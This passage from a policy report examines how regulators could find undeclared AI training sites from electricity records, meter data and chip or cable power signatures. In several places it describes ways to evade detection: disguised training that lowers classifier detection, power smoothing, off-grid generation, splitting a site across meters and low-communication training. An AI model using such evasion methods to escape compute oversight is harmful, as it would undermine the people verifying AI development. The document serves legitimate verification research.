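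A regulator could also compare floor area with electricity use by matching property records to electricity bills. In Koopmanschap and Barten's example, the 10 MW site uses about 4,000 kilowatt-hours per square foot a year, more than a hundred times as much as a hospital. Even 1 MW of chips spread across a 100,000-square-foot warehouse would use 88 kilowatt-hours per square foot, well above a supermarket. The regulator could use this ratio to rule out most hospitals, hotels, offices and shops, leaving data centers, crypto mines, telephone exchanges and energy-intensive factories.

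### Crypto mines

Cryptocurrency mines resemble training sites more closely than any of these customers do. They are buildings or containers full of computers that run day and night with few staff. Miners earn new coins when their computers guess the answer to a cryptographic puzzle, so nearly all the running cost is electricity.

In 2023 and early 2024, the EIA identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. It searched trade publications, company financial reports, news articles and the internet, and used mining companies' replies to letters from members of Congress. It matched some of the mines to power plants that already report to it.

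The agency's best-known figure, 10,275 MW, is the combined maximum demand of the 101 mines whose capacity it could find. Koopmanschap and Barten misread it as the total for all 137 mines. The agency had both a capacity and a location for only 52 mines, so it could not map about half of the mines whose size it knew. The 52 are in 21 states, mostly in Texas, Georgia and New York.

Most of these mines are too large, at least by power, to be in the range of a dispersed run. The 101 mines of known size average about 102 MW, or 94 MW without the two at a former aluminum smelter in Rockdale, Texas, which have an expected demand of up to 500 MW each. The EIA also notes that individual sites can have 10,000 to 20,000 machines, which would draw 30 to 60 MW at roughly 3 kW each. It did not publish the full distribution of sizes, but if no mine exceeds 500 MW, at most 83 of the 101 can be at or below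 20 MW. Adding the 36 of unknown size raises the maximum to 119. The real number is probably much lower, since reaching 119 would require nearly all the rest to be as large as the Rockdale mines.

Small mines are missing partly because financial reports and news articles mostly concern large companies. Truthout's *Crypto Mining May Use More Electricity Than the Entire State of Washington* adds that small mines often need no local permit and frequently move to find cheaper power. Private contracts with utilities often hide larger operators' energy use. A hidden training site would have similar advantages, so the EIA's experience suggests that a search of public documents alone would find the large sites and miss many of the small ones.

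The EIA's other estimate is too imprecise to show how many mines the agency missed. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates Bitcoin's worldwide electricity use from the network's total computing power, assuming that miners use a typical mix of machines and run them only when profitable. The EIA multiplied the result by the American share, about 38 percent in January 2022, and got 25 to 91 terawatt-hours for 2023. The mines on its list would use about 70 terawatt-hours a year if they ran at 80 percent of capacity, a rate based on information from a few sites. Both figures are so uncertain that they would be consistent even if several hundred unlisted mines of a few megawatts each were running.

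The mandatory survey that the agency dropped after miners sued would have helped fill the gap. The White House budget office approved it on January 26, 2024, and the agency had planned to collect monthly data from February to July. *The Federal Government Still Does Not Know How Much Electricity Crypto Mining Uses*, an article on a small cryptocurrency website, says the survey ended on March 1, 2024, and that the agency agreed in a settlement to destroy the data it had already received. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better tracking of existing and planned mines as an option for the federal government.

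Since then, some miners have switched to AI, which earns more from the same grid connection. Core Scientific, one of the largest American miners, agreed in 2024 to house chips for the cloud company CoreWeave, and another miner, IREN, signed a large contract with Microsoft in 2025. The companies announced these projects openly, and most are far larger than 20 MW. But they show that a customer listed as a crypto mine may be running AI a year or two later, with the same account, the same substation and about the same demand. About 100 MW, or one percent of the capacity on the EIA's list, would be enough for the Grok 4-sized training run in the first section's example.

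Converting a crypto mine to AI training requires physical work. The EIA describes mining machines as modular units that operators often stack in containers and can move quickly. AI servers are heavier, cost far more and need faster networks and usually better cooling. A regulator could therefore treat building permits and equipment deliveries at a known mine as reasons to revisit it, which is easier than finding an unknown site.

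### How many customers have a flat load

Most of the 25,000 customers use noticeably more electricity by day than by night, so a verifier with meter data would first pick out those with a high load factor. Koopmanschap and Barten list the types of customers without a strong daily rhythm: data centers, crypto mines, buildings with heavy refrigeration, telephone exchanges, and factories with continuous processes. Hospitals never close, but they use their lighting, ventilation and operating rooms more by day, so a strict load factor threshold would exclude many of them.

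The average load factor of a group of customers gives an idea of how many have flat loads. Suppose that flat customers have a load factor of 0.9 and all others have the 0.5 of a typical business. If the group's load factor is 0.6, flat customers account for a quarter of its peak demand. At 0.55 their share is an eighth, and at 0.65 it is three-eighths. Large customers as a group probably have a load factor above 0.5, because they include so much continuous industry, but the Illinois figures do not show how far above.

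A quarter of 25,000 is about 6,000 customers, and the other two assumptions give about 3,000 and 9,000. Uncertainty in the total widens the range to 2,000 to 12,000. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, and they are more likely to be too high than too low, because customers with flat demand, such as chemical works, tend to be large and so make up a smaller share of customers than of demand.

The 6,000 customers include data centers. Subtracting the previous section's estimate of 350 to 2,800 data centers leaves about 3,200 to 5,700 other customers. At most 119 of these could be crypto mines on the EIA's list, so most would be factories, cold stores and other sites with machinery that runs all night. An industry code, a look at the building or the ratio of electricity to floor area would often be enough to distinguish these from a training site. Data centers and crypto mines are the hardest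 to distinguish.

Some grid authorities already collect the data a verifier would need for a better estimate. In a presentation on Ontario's program for large customers, the Ontario Ministry of Energy (2022) said participants must report their consumption, average monthly peak and industry code every year. A customer that used 40 gigawatt-hours with an average monthly peak of 5 MW would have a load factor of 0.91. Counting such customers by industry would take little work. But the ministry receives the consumption and peak figures in anonymized form, so it could learn how many customers have loads this flat without learning who they are.

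Texas has better records for finding individual sites. *The Value of Mapping Electric Service Identifier* (2025), from ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, describes the file kept for every point of service. Each file includes the meter type, load profile class, price category, supplying substation, and dates of earlier connections and disconnections. A regulator could use these files to list flat loads that started recently or to find several near one substation. However, the load profile class is a broad billing category, so the regulator would also need the meter readings, which ERCOT receives, to calculate a customer's actual load factor.

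### Flat loads that switch off

A customer with a high load factor can still turn off its machines sometimes. The EIA reports that crypto miners reduce their use when wholesale prices rise, and that grid operators pay them to stop during peak demand. In Texas, the main incentive is how the grid operator divides the cost of transmission lines. Each large customer's share depends on how much power it draws at the grid's highest peak in each of four summer months. According to ERCOT's *Strategic Discussion on Resource Adequacy and the Role of Demand Response* (2026), this method drives most of the state's demand response, in which customers cut their use when the grid is short of power.

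These pauses barely affect the load factor. A mine that shuts down for 100 hours a year uses about 1 percent less electricity over the year, so its load still looks flat in yearly totals. Hourly readings show the pauses, and a verifier could compare them with prices.

Training sites have less reason to cut their power use when prices rise. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the first section's group of 16 H100s costs about $16,000 a year, or 3 percent of the chips' purchase price, so an idle hour wastes far more in chip value than it saves in electricity. A crypto mine that stops shutting down during price spikes would deserve a visit, since it may have replaced its machines with AI servers. But a steady load through price spikes is weak evidence on its own, because cold stores have to keep their goods frozen, many chemical plants cannot stop safely, and customers on fixed-price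 contracts don't pay more during spikes.

### What the meter leaves out

Utility statistics omit the electricity that customers generate for themselves. Paper and chemical plants often burn waste or gas to produce steam and power together, so the grid supplies only part of the electricity they use. A plant that uses 15 MW but generates 10 MW itself appears in the records as a 5 MW customer, and its recorded demand varies widely if its generator often stops. This omission makes the Illinois estimate somewhat too low.

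Some crypto mines get their power directly from a power plant and may have no utility bill. The EIA found five small plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania where miners had set up. The plants' combined output rose sharply from 2021, and the share used on site grew. The agency could see this because nearly every US power plant has to report its generation. A verifier should therefore look for unexplained increases in power plants' on-site use as well as for new customers. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation the main weakness of power monitoring, though generators leave other evidence, such as fuel deliveries, permits and exhaust heat.

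One meter can also serve several customers. A landlord may buy power for a whole industrial park through one meter, and a colocation operator does the same for its tenants. A hospital with a peak demand of 3 MW and an average of 1.8 MW has a load factor of 0.6. If a tenant on its campus added a constant 1 MW, the load factor would rise only to 0.7, and a search for flat loads would miss the account. But the hospital's lowest demand at night would also rise by 1 MW, so a comparison with the previous year's readings would reveal the change.

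The opposite problem occurs when one site has several meters. A 3 MW site with four equal connections appears as four customers of 0.75 MW, each below a 1 MW threshold. To add them up, a regulator has to match accounts by address, owner or substation. The substation field in the Texas records helps, but national statistics that count customers by size cannot show which accounts belong together.

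## Power measurements: what AI training looks like at the electricity meter

In 15-minute meter readings, an AI training site looks like a flat load, much like a crypto mine or a cold-storage warehouse. But from second to second, its power can fall by a third or more and recover, repeatedly, throughout the training run. A meter must take at least two readings a second to record the fastest of these swings reliably. Utility billing meters take readings far less often, and the American rules that would put faster recorders at data centers mainly concern sites of 20 MW or more.

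### Why the power swings

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, every chip first processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. Its arithmetic units are almost fully busy, and it draws close to its rated power. The chips then combine their results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. During this exchange, their arithmetic units are mostly unused, and their power draw falls toward the idle level. No chip can begin the next step until the slowest has finished, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

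*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle using production data from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Developers overlap part of the exchange with computation to save time, but most large jobs still have a substantial wait at the end of each step.

Other pauses last longer. The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which it can resume after a failure, and the chips do little while the copy is written to storage. A hardware fault can stop the whole job until engineers or software restart it. Power then has time to fall to idle. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that large clusters can shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second. This happens every few seconds at the end of a step, and every few minutes because of checkpoints, restarts and faults.

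Most of this variation in power reaches the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of 160 documents, explains that a chip can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply holds the incoming current steady for one or two AC cycles. A whole site therefore takes roughly 50 milliseconds to change its power draw, which is still far shorter than a training step. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes the same pattern appearing in the rack, then the data center, and finally at the utility connection.

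### How deep and how fast

In 2024 Meta reported that training its Llama 3 models could change a data center's power by tens of megawatts in an instant. The next year, Choukse and colleagues published a trace of such swings, recorded on racks of H100 servers during a large training job. They report that dips can come anywhere from once a second to once every few tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Most of the variation in their trace is between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), so each cycle lasts from about a third of a second to five seconds. Jensen and colleagues tested their equipment with a version of the same trace and found that its largest dips come about every 22 seconds. A 22-second pattern with smaller, faster dips inside it would fit both descriptions.

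Other measurements show different periods. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) analyzes power data that the National Laboratory of the Rockies collected from individual servers, and finds training steps of 10 to 13 seconds. Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia, found a cycle of about 0.40 Hz, or 2.5 seconds, in a year of grid records. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that this cycle came from the computing workload, though Dominion's engineers first took it for a grid stability problem. Dominion's record is especially relevant to a verifier because it comes from the utility's side of the connection.

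The shape varies too. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes brief dips in an otherwise high load, bursts of computing separated by short idle periods, and a sustained square wave. Some jobs also have a faster ripple of 5 to 30 Hz during the high-power phase. A verifier who searched for one fixed period or shape would miss many training runs.

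How far power falls at the meter during a pause is harder to establish, because most published traces come from chips, servers or racks. Jensen and colleagues calculate that the draw of 50,000 H100s might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW, an 80 percent drop. But 35 MW is 700 watts per chip, which leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling. Scher and Thiergart's figures add 600 watts of other equipment per H100. With that equipment included, if only the chips' power falls, the IT load drops by 43 percent and the draw of a site with a PUE of 1.4 drops by 31 percent. The true drop could be larger, since the servers' other processors, memory and fans also do less work during a pause.

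Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, likewise simulate a drop of about 30 percent, a figure taken from earlier published measurements. Some people in the industry give larger figures. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, reports that the founder of a power equipment company told Bloomberg that half the load of a gigawatt data center can flicker on and off every few seconds. That is possible for some jobs, but the founder has a commercial interest in the claim because the company sells a remedy.

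Power draw at a small site devoted to one run should swing by the same proportion as at a large one, because all the chips take part. A site shared by many jobs has a steadier load. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) gives the usual rule that the combined swing of N unsynchronized jobs grows with the square root of N, while their average load grows with N. The power draw of sixteen equal jobs would therefore swing a quarter as much as that of one job with the same total power. The paper also examines whether separate jobs under a common power limit could synchronize, which would make their swings add up in full.

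Public data are still limited. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), an open dataset, has power readings from individual chips every 100 milliseconds during inference and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), but operators and utilities mostly don't publish whole-site records. Cheerla and Yogarathnam find that nearly all simulation studies of these power swings use load profiles that are synthetic or reconstructed from computer activity. There is strong evidence that training causes regular swings, but the evidence for how large they are at the meter of a 1 to 20 MW site is mostly indirect.

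### Other loads compared

A verifier with only hourly data would look for a load with no daily cycle. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training's hourly power use to that of a large, fairly constant industrial load. Power use for inference, which is running a finished model for users, rises and falls with users' daily and weekly activity.

Training and inference may differ only slightly in load factor. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) uses a simulation tool from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to produce typical daily profiles, with load factors of 98.7 percent for training, 92.3 percent for inference and 95.4 percent for a mixture. A few checkpoints, a failed cooling unit or a warm afternoon could obscure the six-point gap between training and inference. The timing of the variation is better evidence than its size, because inference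 should dip at the same hours every night. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) scales server measurements up to simulated facilities and shows clear daily, weekly and seasonal patterns.

The power draw of ordinary cloud servers also follows user demand, and it doesn't rise and fall in unison every few seconds. Jensen and colleagues explain that a cloud data center runs tens or hundreds of millions of tiny jobs with staggered starts, so its total power changes over minutes or hours. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) likewise describes traditional data centers as smooth loads with a daily cycle.

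For the remaining loads, the comparison is based on how the machines work. Bitcoin miners make guesses independently of each other and don't need to pause together, so a mine's power draw should be steady from second to second, apart from shutdowns when electricity is expensive. Scientific simulations are more like training. Many divide a problem among thousands of processors that alternate between computing and exchanging results, so a supercomputer's power draw can swing in the same way.

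A factory can have larger power swings than any of these. An electric arc furnace draws power erratically while it melts scrap, and a big motor causes a surge when it starts. Stamping presses and molding machines resemble training more closely because they repeat the same cycle every few seconds. But they usually stop for breaks and shift changes, and a factory with many such machines rarely synchronizes them.

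| Load | Load factor | Daily cycle | Variation over seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | 0.99 (simulated) | None | Regular, perhaps a third of the load |
| AI inference | 0.92 (simulated) | Follows users | Irregular, with a faint rhythm in some servers |
| Ordinary cloud servers | Fairly high | Follows users | Small |
| Scientific computing | High when busy | Weak | Regular in some jobs |
| Crypto mine | Near 1 between shutdowns | None, but stops when prices are high | Small |
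| Factory with furnaces or motors | Varies widely | Follows shifts | Large, either erratic or repetitive |

*The entries for scientific computing, crypto mines and factories are expectations, not measurements.*

During inference, the power draw of servers measured at the National Laboratory of the Rockies had a distinct peak at a period of about 0.75 seconds, or 1.3 Hz. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that searches between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, a range that includes this peak, but they simulated inference without one. The basic rhythm of training in the laboratory's data, one step every 10 to 13 seconds, is too slow for that range. The range can be extended downward, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, but the detector then has to analyze longer stretches of data at a time.

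The inference rhythm should be weaker at the site's meter than at a single server. A site that draws 5 MW with a PUE of 1.4 can power about 340 servers with eight H100s each. If each server handled users independently, their rhythms would mostly cancel out, and the site's power would swing about one-eighteenth as much as a single server's, as a share of its average. The rhythms would cancel less if one large model ran across many servers.

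Electrical equipment can also produce regular power swings that don't come from the workload. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power controller of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, adds a component between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the load varies. Dominion once recorded an oscillation of nearly 15 Hz that lasted about two hours and came from the backup power units of one data center. A regular swing is therefore a reason to look more closely at a site, but experiments are needed to determine how well software can distinguish training from other sources of similar swings.

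### What each instrument records

Suppose a 5 MW site runs one training job. Its chips alternate between computing for two seconds, while the site draws 5 MW, and exchanging results for one second, while it draws 2.5 MW. This swing of half the load is larger than the estimate above, but it keeps the numbers simple. The site draws 4.17 MW on average.

| Instrument | Record of the site |
|---|---|
| Monthly bill | About 3,040 megawatt-hours, with a peak demand of 4.17 MW |
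| Meter with 15-minute readings | 4.17 MW in every interval |
| Grid telemetry with a snapshot every 4 seconds | 5, 5 and 2.5 MW, repeated every 12 seconds |
| Meter with one-second averages | Swings of 1.25 to 2.5 MW |
| Meter with 20 readings a second | The full swing, with 60 readings per cycle |
| Phasor measurement unit (30 or 60 readings a second) | The full swing, with 90 or 180 readings per cycle |
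| Fault recorder that starts on a trigger | Nothing until a disturbance on the grid sets it off |

The 15-minute meter data does not show the swing because each reading is an average of 300 complete cycles. Averaging over a window of τ seconds multiplies the amplitude of a swing of frequency f by |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|. For this site's three-second cycle, a one-second window preserves 83 percent of the swing, while a 15-minute window preserves at most about 0.1 percent. The peak demand on the bill is also a 15-minute average, so the site appears to have a load factor of 1.00. The load factor is 0.83 when calculated from the site's true peak of 5 MW.

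Unlike an average, a snapshot records the site's power at a single moment. Snapshots taken every four seconds catch a different point in the cycle each time, so they show the full depth of the swing but a false period of 12 seconds. Snapshots taken every three seconds would always catch the same point and show a flat load. A verifier with only slow telemetry could therefore find that a site's power is unsteady without learning how long its training steps are.

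Kimpson and colleagues conclude from simulations that a meter should take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. They assume training steps of 0.7 to 2 seconds, and a one-second average would erase a one-second cycle. Slower steps are easier to record, and one-second averages would preserve about 98 percent of the power swing from the 10-to-13-second steps in the laboratory's data. Phasor measurement units, which utilities use to monitor the grid, are more than fast enough for steps of either length.

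If a utility's archive holds only 15-minute averages, nobody can recover the power swings from it, so fast recording has to begin while the suspected run is under way. A first look doesn't require weeks of data, since Kimpson and colleagues' detector works on five-minute stretches.

### Who would install the recorders

Grid safety is the main reason for installing more recorders. Large data centers can drop off the grid all at once, as about 1,500 MW did in northern Virginia in July 2024, and engineers have few good records of how they behave. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's power grids, issued an alert at its highest level on May 4, 2026.

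NERC's alert *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies. The sixth is for transmission owners to install recorders at data centers and other computational loads, or get access to recorders already there. The recorders should run continuously at a lower resolution and switch to a higher one during disturbances. The continuous record would be the useful part for a verifier, if "lower resolution" still means several readings a second. Under the alert, the sampling rate is to be settled for each facility.

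The first and third actions would give a regulator information about how sites are used. Under the first, planners would find out what each site is for, with AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining as separate answers. Under the third, a significant change of use would be a reason for new studies. NERC's example is converting a crypto mine or data warehouse to AI training. Operators would supply this information, as they do for the EU register. But if an operator declared ordinary cloud computing and its site's power draw then showed a deep, regular swing, the measurements would contradict the declaration.

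None of the seven actions is compulsory. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3, but NERC cannot penalize them for declining to install anything. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that NERC's board adopted its first reliability standards for computational loads on October 26, 2026. Those standards will be binding, but they were not yet enforceable in November.

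Most sites below 20 MW will probably fall outside these rules. The alert refers to a proposed register of large computing customers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026), a customer would have to register if it had at least 20 MW of connected load at a single connection point, a connection of at least 60 kilovolts, and at least 1 MW of computing. A stand-alone 5 MW site is below the 20 MW threshold, and it would normally connect to a local line at a much lower voltage. Australia's new rule on how large electronic loads must behave during grid faults applies only from 30 MW.

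The 20 MW threshold applies to everything behind the connection, however, so the proposal would cover some small training sites indirectly. It would cover a tenant using 5 MW on a 40 MW colocation campus, through the landlord, and 1 MW of computers inside a 25 MW factory with a high-voltage connection. On the campus, a recorder at the main connection would register the tenant's 2.5 MW swing as about 6 percent of the total. That is probably enough to notice, but the recording would not show which tenant caused it.

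For other sites in this range, a regulator would have to require recorders or install its own. Maksimov, in *Information Is Power*, wants Congress to make data centers report electricity use separately for training and inference, but these reports would not include half-second readings. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a power meter clamped around an input cable, which a verifier could add to an existing building and protect against tampering. The utility could install one on its own side of the connection without entering the site.

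By the very rough estimate in the previous section, 6,000 American customers between 1 and 20 MW have flat loads. A regulator with 100 portable recorders would need 120 days to visit them all, leaving a recorder at each site for two days. It could save most of that time by first ruling out customers whose business is obvious. Neighbors might help identify a few more sites, because rapid swings in power use can make their lights flicker. A utility that receives complaints about flicker has its own reason to send a recorder.

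### Power smoothing

Operators of large sites have reason to reduce the swings because they can damage equipment. Malik reports cracked turbines, broken cranks on gas engines and cooling systems that wear out early. Choukse and colleagues describe three remedies: extra computation that keeps chips busy during pauses, chip settings that limit how quickly and how far power can fall, and batteries in the racks. The first two waste energy. In one simulation, the chip settings wasted about 10.5 percent. Batteries waste less but wear out, and Malik reports that some operators have had to replace them within months or weeks.

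Companies adopt these measures to protect their equipment and the grid, but the measures also weaken the signature of training at the meter. A steady load from a site full of AI chips therefore doesn't prove that the site isn't training. If a verifier knows that a site has a large battery, they can ask for a second meter between the battery and the computers, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest.

Grid rules give small sites less reason to smooth their power. Southern Company, a utility in the southeastern United States, limits power swings by large customers on its transmission lines to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz. A 5 MW site could switch its entire load on and off without reaching that limit. But some small sites will have smoothing because Nvidia includes it in its GB200 chips. Sites with their own generators need smoothing more than most. Malik heard that turbines had cracked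 at much smaller data centers in the United Kingdom.

### Several sites on one run

When sites train synchronously, their power draw rises and falls together. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes jobs that span several campuses and cause matching fluctuations at several substations. It proposes detecting these jobs from the telemetry that grid operators use to monitor and control their networks. The method needs no examples of known training sites because it compares substations with each other.

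*Real-Time Edge-based Detection of Correlated AI Data-Center Load Episodes* (2026) gives the variance of the total power of N sites as Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ], where σ² is the power variance of each site and ρ is the average correlation between pairs of sites. The factor in brackets is 1 if the sites are independent and N if they are perfectly correlated.

Twenty copies of the 5 MW site would draw 83 MW on average. Each site's draw has a standard deviation of 1.2 MW, so the standard deviation of the total would be about 5 MW if their swings were independent and 24 MW if they were synchronized. A utility that served all twenty could easily notice synchronized swings.

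Low-communication training removes most of this correlation. The chips within each site still compute and exchange results in sync, so each site's meter registers the swing. But the sites no longer wait for each other after every step, so their cycles drift apart. In DiLoCo, the sites merge their changes as rarely as every 500 steps, or every 25 minutes at three seconds a step.

The published traces come from ordinary synchronous jobs, so we can only infer whether the merges would be visible. If the sites train a model with 100 billion parameters and exchange two bytes per parameter, sending the resulting 200 gigabytes over a 25-gigabit-per-second link takes 64 seconds. If the chips wait during the transfer, each site's draw falls from an average of 4.17 MW to 2.5 MW for about a minute. A recorder with one-minute readings would show the dip clearly. Even a 15-minute average would be about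 3 percent lower in any interval that contained a merge.

A 3 percent dip at one site would not reveal training, but all the sites on the same training run would dip at the same time. If unrelated fluctuations have a standard deviation of 2 percent, the 15-minute readings from two of these sites would have a correlation of about 0.3. A week of readings from two unrelated sites would typically have a chance correlation of around 0.04, positive or negative. A regulator could compare all 18 million pairs among 6,000 flat-load customers and expect almost no chance correlations as high as 0.3.

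In real data, power use drifts slowly with the weather, which makes chance correlations larger than this calculation assumes. Sites with no hidden training can also have real correlations. *Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data-Center-Dominated Power Systems* (2026) attributes matching variations in power use at separate data centers to shared scheduling software and shared limits on cooling, and adds that tools for analyzing widely scattered sites remain scarce. A company that starts the same nightly task in twelve cities would produce a correlation, though the daily timing would give a regulator a clue to the cause.

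The largest uncertainty is whether the chips wait during the transfer at all. Idle chips are expensive, so developers of low-communication training have a strong incentive to keep them computing, which would shrink or eliminate the shared dip. The sites would still share other interruptions, such as the start and end of the run, but too few for a statistical test. The method also needs readings from every utility that serves the sites.

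## Classification experiments: telling training from other computing by its power use

Software that reads the sensors on AI chips can tell training from other work with about 98 percent accuracy. Nobody has yet published a comparable test at a real building's electricity meter, where a verifier searching for hidden training would need to run it. The closest experiments used a single chip, a rack of scientific computers and a simulated data center. They do not show how often such a test would flag a site that isn't training AI.

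### Sensors on the chips

Rahman and Tajdari ran the broadest experiment, described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They used nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, in machines with up to eight chips. Of their 1,404 runs, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, crypto mining and video rendering. Once a second, they recorded nine readings from each chip's built-in telemetry, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speeds.

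The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and described each window with 166 statistics. A random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of simple decision trees, then labeled each window as training or not. It labeled 98.2 percent of all windows correctly, recognizing 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the others as training.

The classifier also works on unfamiliar chips. When Rahman and Tajdari held back all the data from one chip model and trained the classifier on the other eight, accuracy was at least 99.4 percent. Most of the workloads had probably also run on the other chips, so this mainly tested how well the classifier handles new hardware. When they held back one ordinary workload at a time, accuracy averaged 97.6 percent.

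Training was harder to recognize under a disguise that the classifier had not seen before. Rahman and Tajdari wrote 20 families of programs that make training resemble something else, and tested each family on a classifier that had seen examples of the others. Detection averaged 92 percent but fell as low as 43 percent against a disguise they designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of disguises that spread the work over several chips. This is encouraging for a verifier, because a megawatt site would train on hundreds of chips or more.

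The operator controls the software that reports chip telemetry and could send false readings. Using telemetry to detect training therefore requires chips with tamper-resistant reporting. Someone who runs a hidden site also has no reason to connect it to a monitor. Chip telemetry is better suited to declared sites, or to cloud companies that want to know what their tenants are running.

Power readings alone would probably give worse results, because the other eight signals have no direct counterpart at an electricity meter. A simple average is also not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of the 286 inference setups they checked did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does, so the classifier has to use how the signals change over time.

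An older experiment on a scientific computing cluster used chip sensors to identify which of 26 neural networks a job was training, although it did not separate training from inference. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released recordings of 3,430 labeled jobs on Nvidia V100 chips. Each recording covers about 60 seconds, with seven sensors read nine times a second. The best random forest was right 93 percent of the time for the middle minute of a job, but only 83 percent for the first minute, when different jobs load their data in much the same way.

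The accuracy may be somewhat inflated. Each of the roughly 18,000 recordings comes from a single chip, and many jobs used several chips, so recordings of the same job could be in both the examples the classifier learned from and the test. Nobody disguised a job, and all the jobs were training, so the experiment can't measure how often other computing would be mistaken for training.

### Probes on the power cable

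A verifier who doesn't trust a chip's own reports can clamp a current probe around its power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this with one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, taking 10 million readings a second. Their random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

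The best clue was a brief dip in the chip's power use at the end of each training step. The dip occurs because the chip is updating the model's parameters, which mostly involves moving data instead of calculating. Accuracy was still 95 percent after lowering the rate to 38,000 readings a second, but that is 19,000 times the two readings a second that Kimpson and colleagues recommend for a building.

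Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, testing each on a classifier trained on examples of the other three. The classifier detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp list the slowdown.

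Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same chip model and kind of probe, but gave the software no examples of training. Instead, the software learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in 62 runs, using one small language model and taking about 200,000 readings a second. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, though Kimpson did not tune the disguises to defeat it. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of windows in which the model was generating text and 0.1 percent of those in which the chip was idle.

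Kimpson then ran the software as a continuous monitor that raises an alarm when three of five successive windows look wrong. It found all 188 complete episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, a rate of nearly three a day for one chip. That estimate is weak because the chip was idle for all but 29 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms in those 29 minutes, but a test that short cannot rule out a rate of six an hour.

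The method needs a declaration to compare with, which is the larger problem for a search among unknown buildings. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time on non-AI work that the operator had not declared. The method could help an inspector watch a declared inference site, if the inspector supervises the recording of the examples and repeats it on several days. When the examples came from a single day, the software flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.

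Kimpson's recordings also provided a test of two classifiers from a paper by Gargiulo and Kulp. The classifier trained with examples of disguised training caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labeled every window of prompt processing, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's text, as training. The classifier trained without those examples mislabeled only 2.4 percent of prompt processing but completely missed one of the three hidden runs. The two studies sampled and filtered the current differently, which may explain some of these errors.

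### From one chip to a building

Most of these experiments measured one job at a time. *HAWC-Leak* (Chowdhury, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also did this, and identified tasks on specialized processors from their power use with 100 percent accuracy. A building's meter, however, measures the combined power of all the jobs.

Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, put one sensor on the power feed of a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and recorded the current 120 times a second. They ran 12 scientific programs 50 times each and used a random forest classifier to identify them. When one program ran alone, precision (the share of identifications that were right) and recall (the share of runs that the classifier found) were as high as 90 percent for most programs. When other programs were also running, the classifier still reached up to 97 percent precision and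 95 percent recall for some programs, but results for others were modest.

The rack had no AI chips, and nobody tried to hide a program. If each server drew 250 watts, the rack drew about 9 kilowatts, and a 5 MW site draws more than 500 times as much.

Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. With ordinary workloads, the chip's power explained 80 percent of the variation at the wall. They did not test whether their classifier could work from the plug's readings alone. Some disguises kept the computer's main processor busy, which added more than 100 watts that the plug measured but the chip's sensors missed. A building meter would also include that extra power, mixed with the power of everything else on the site.

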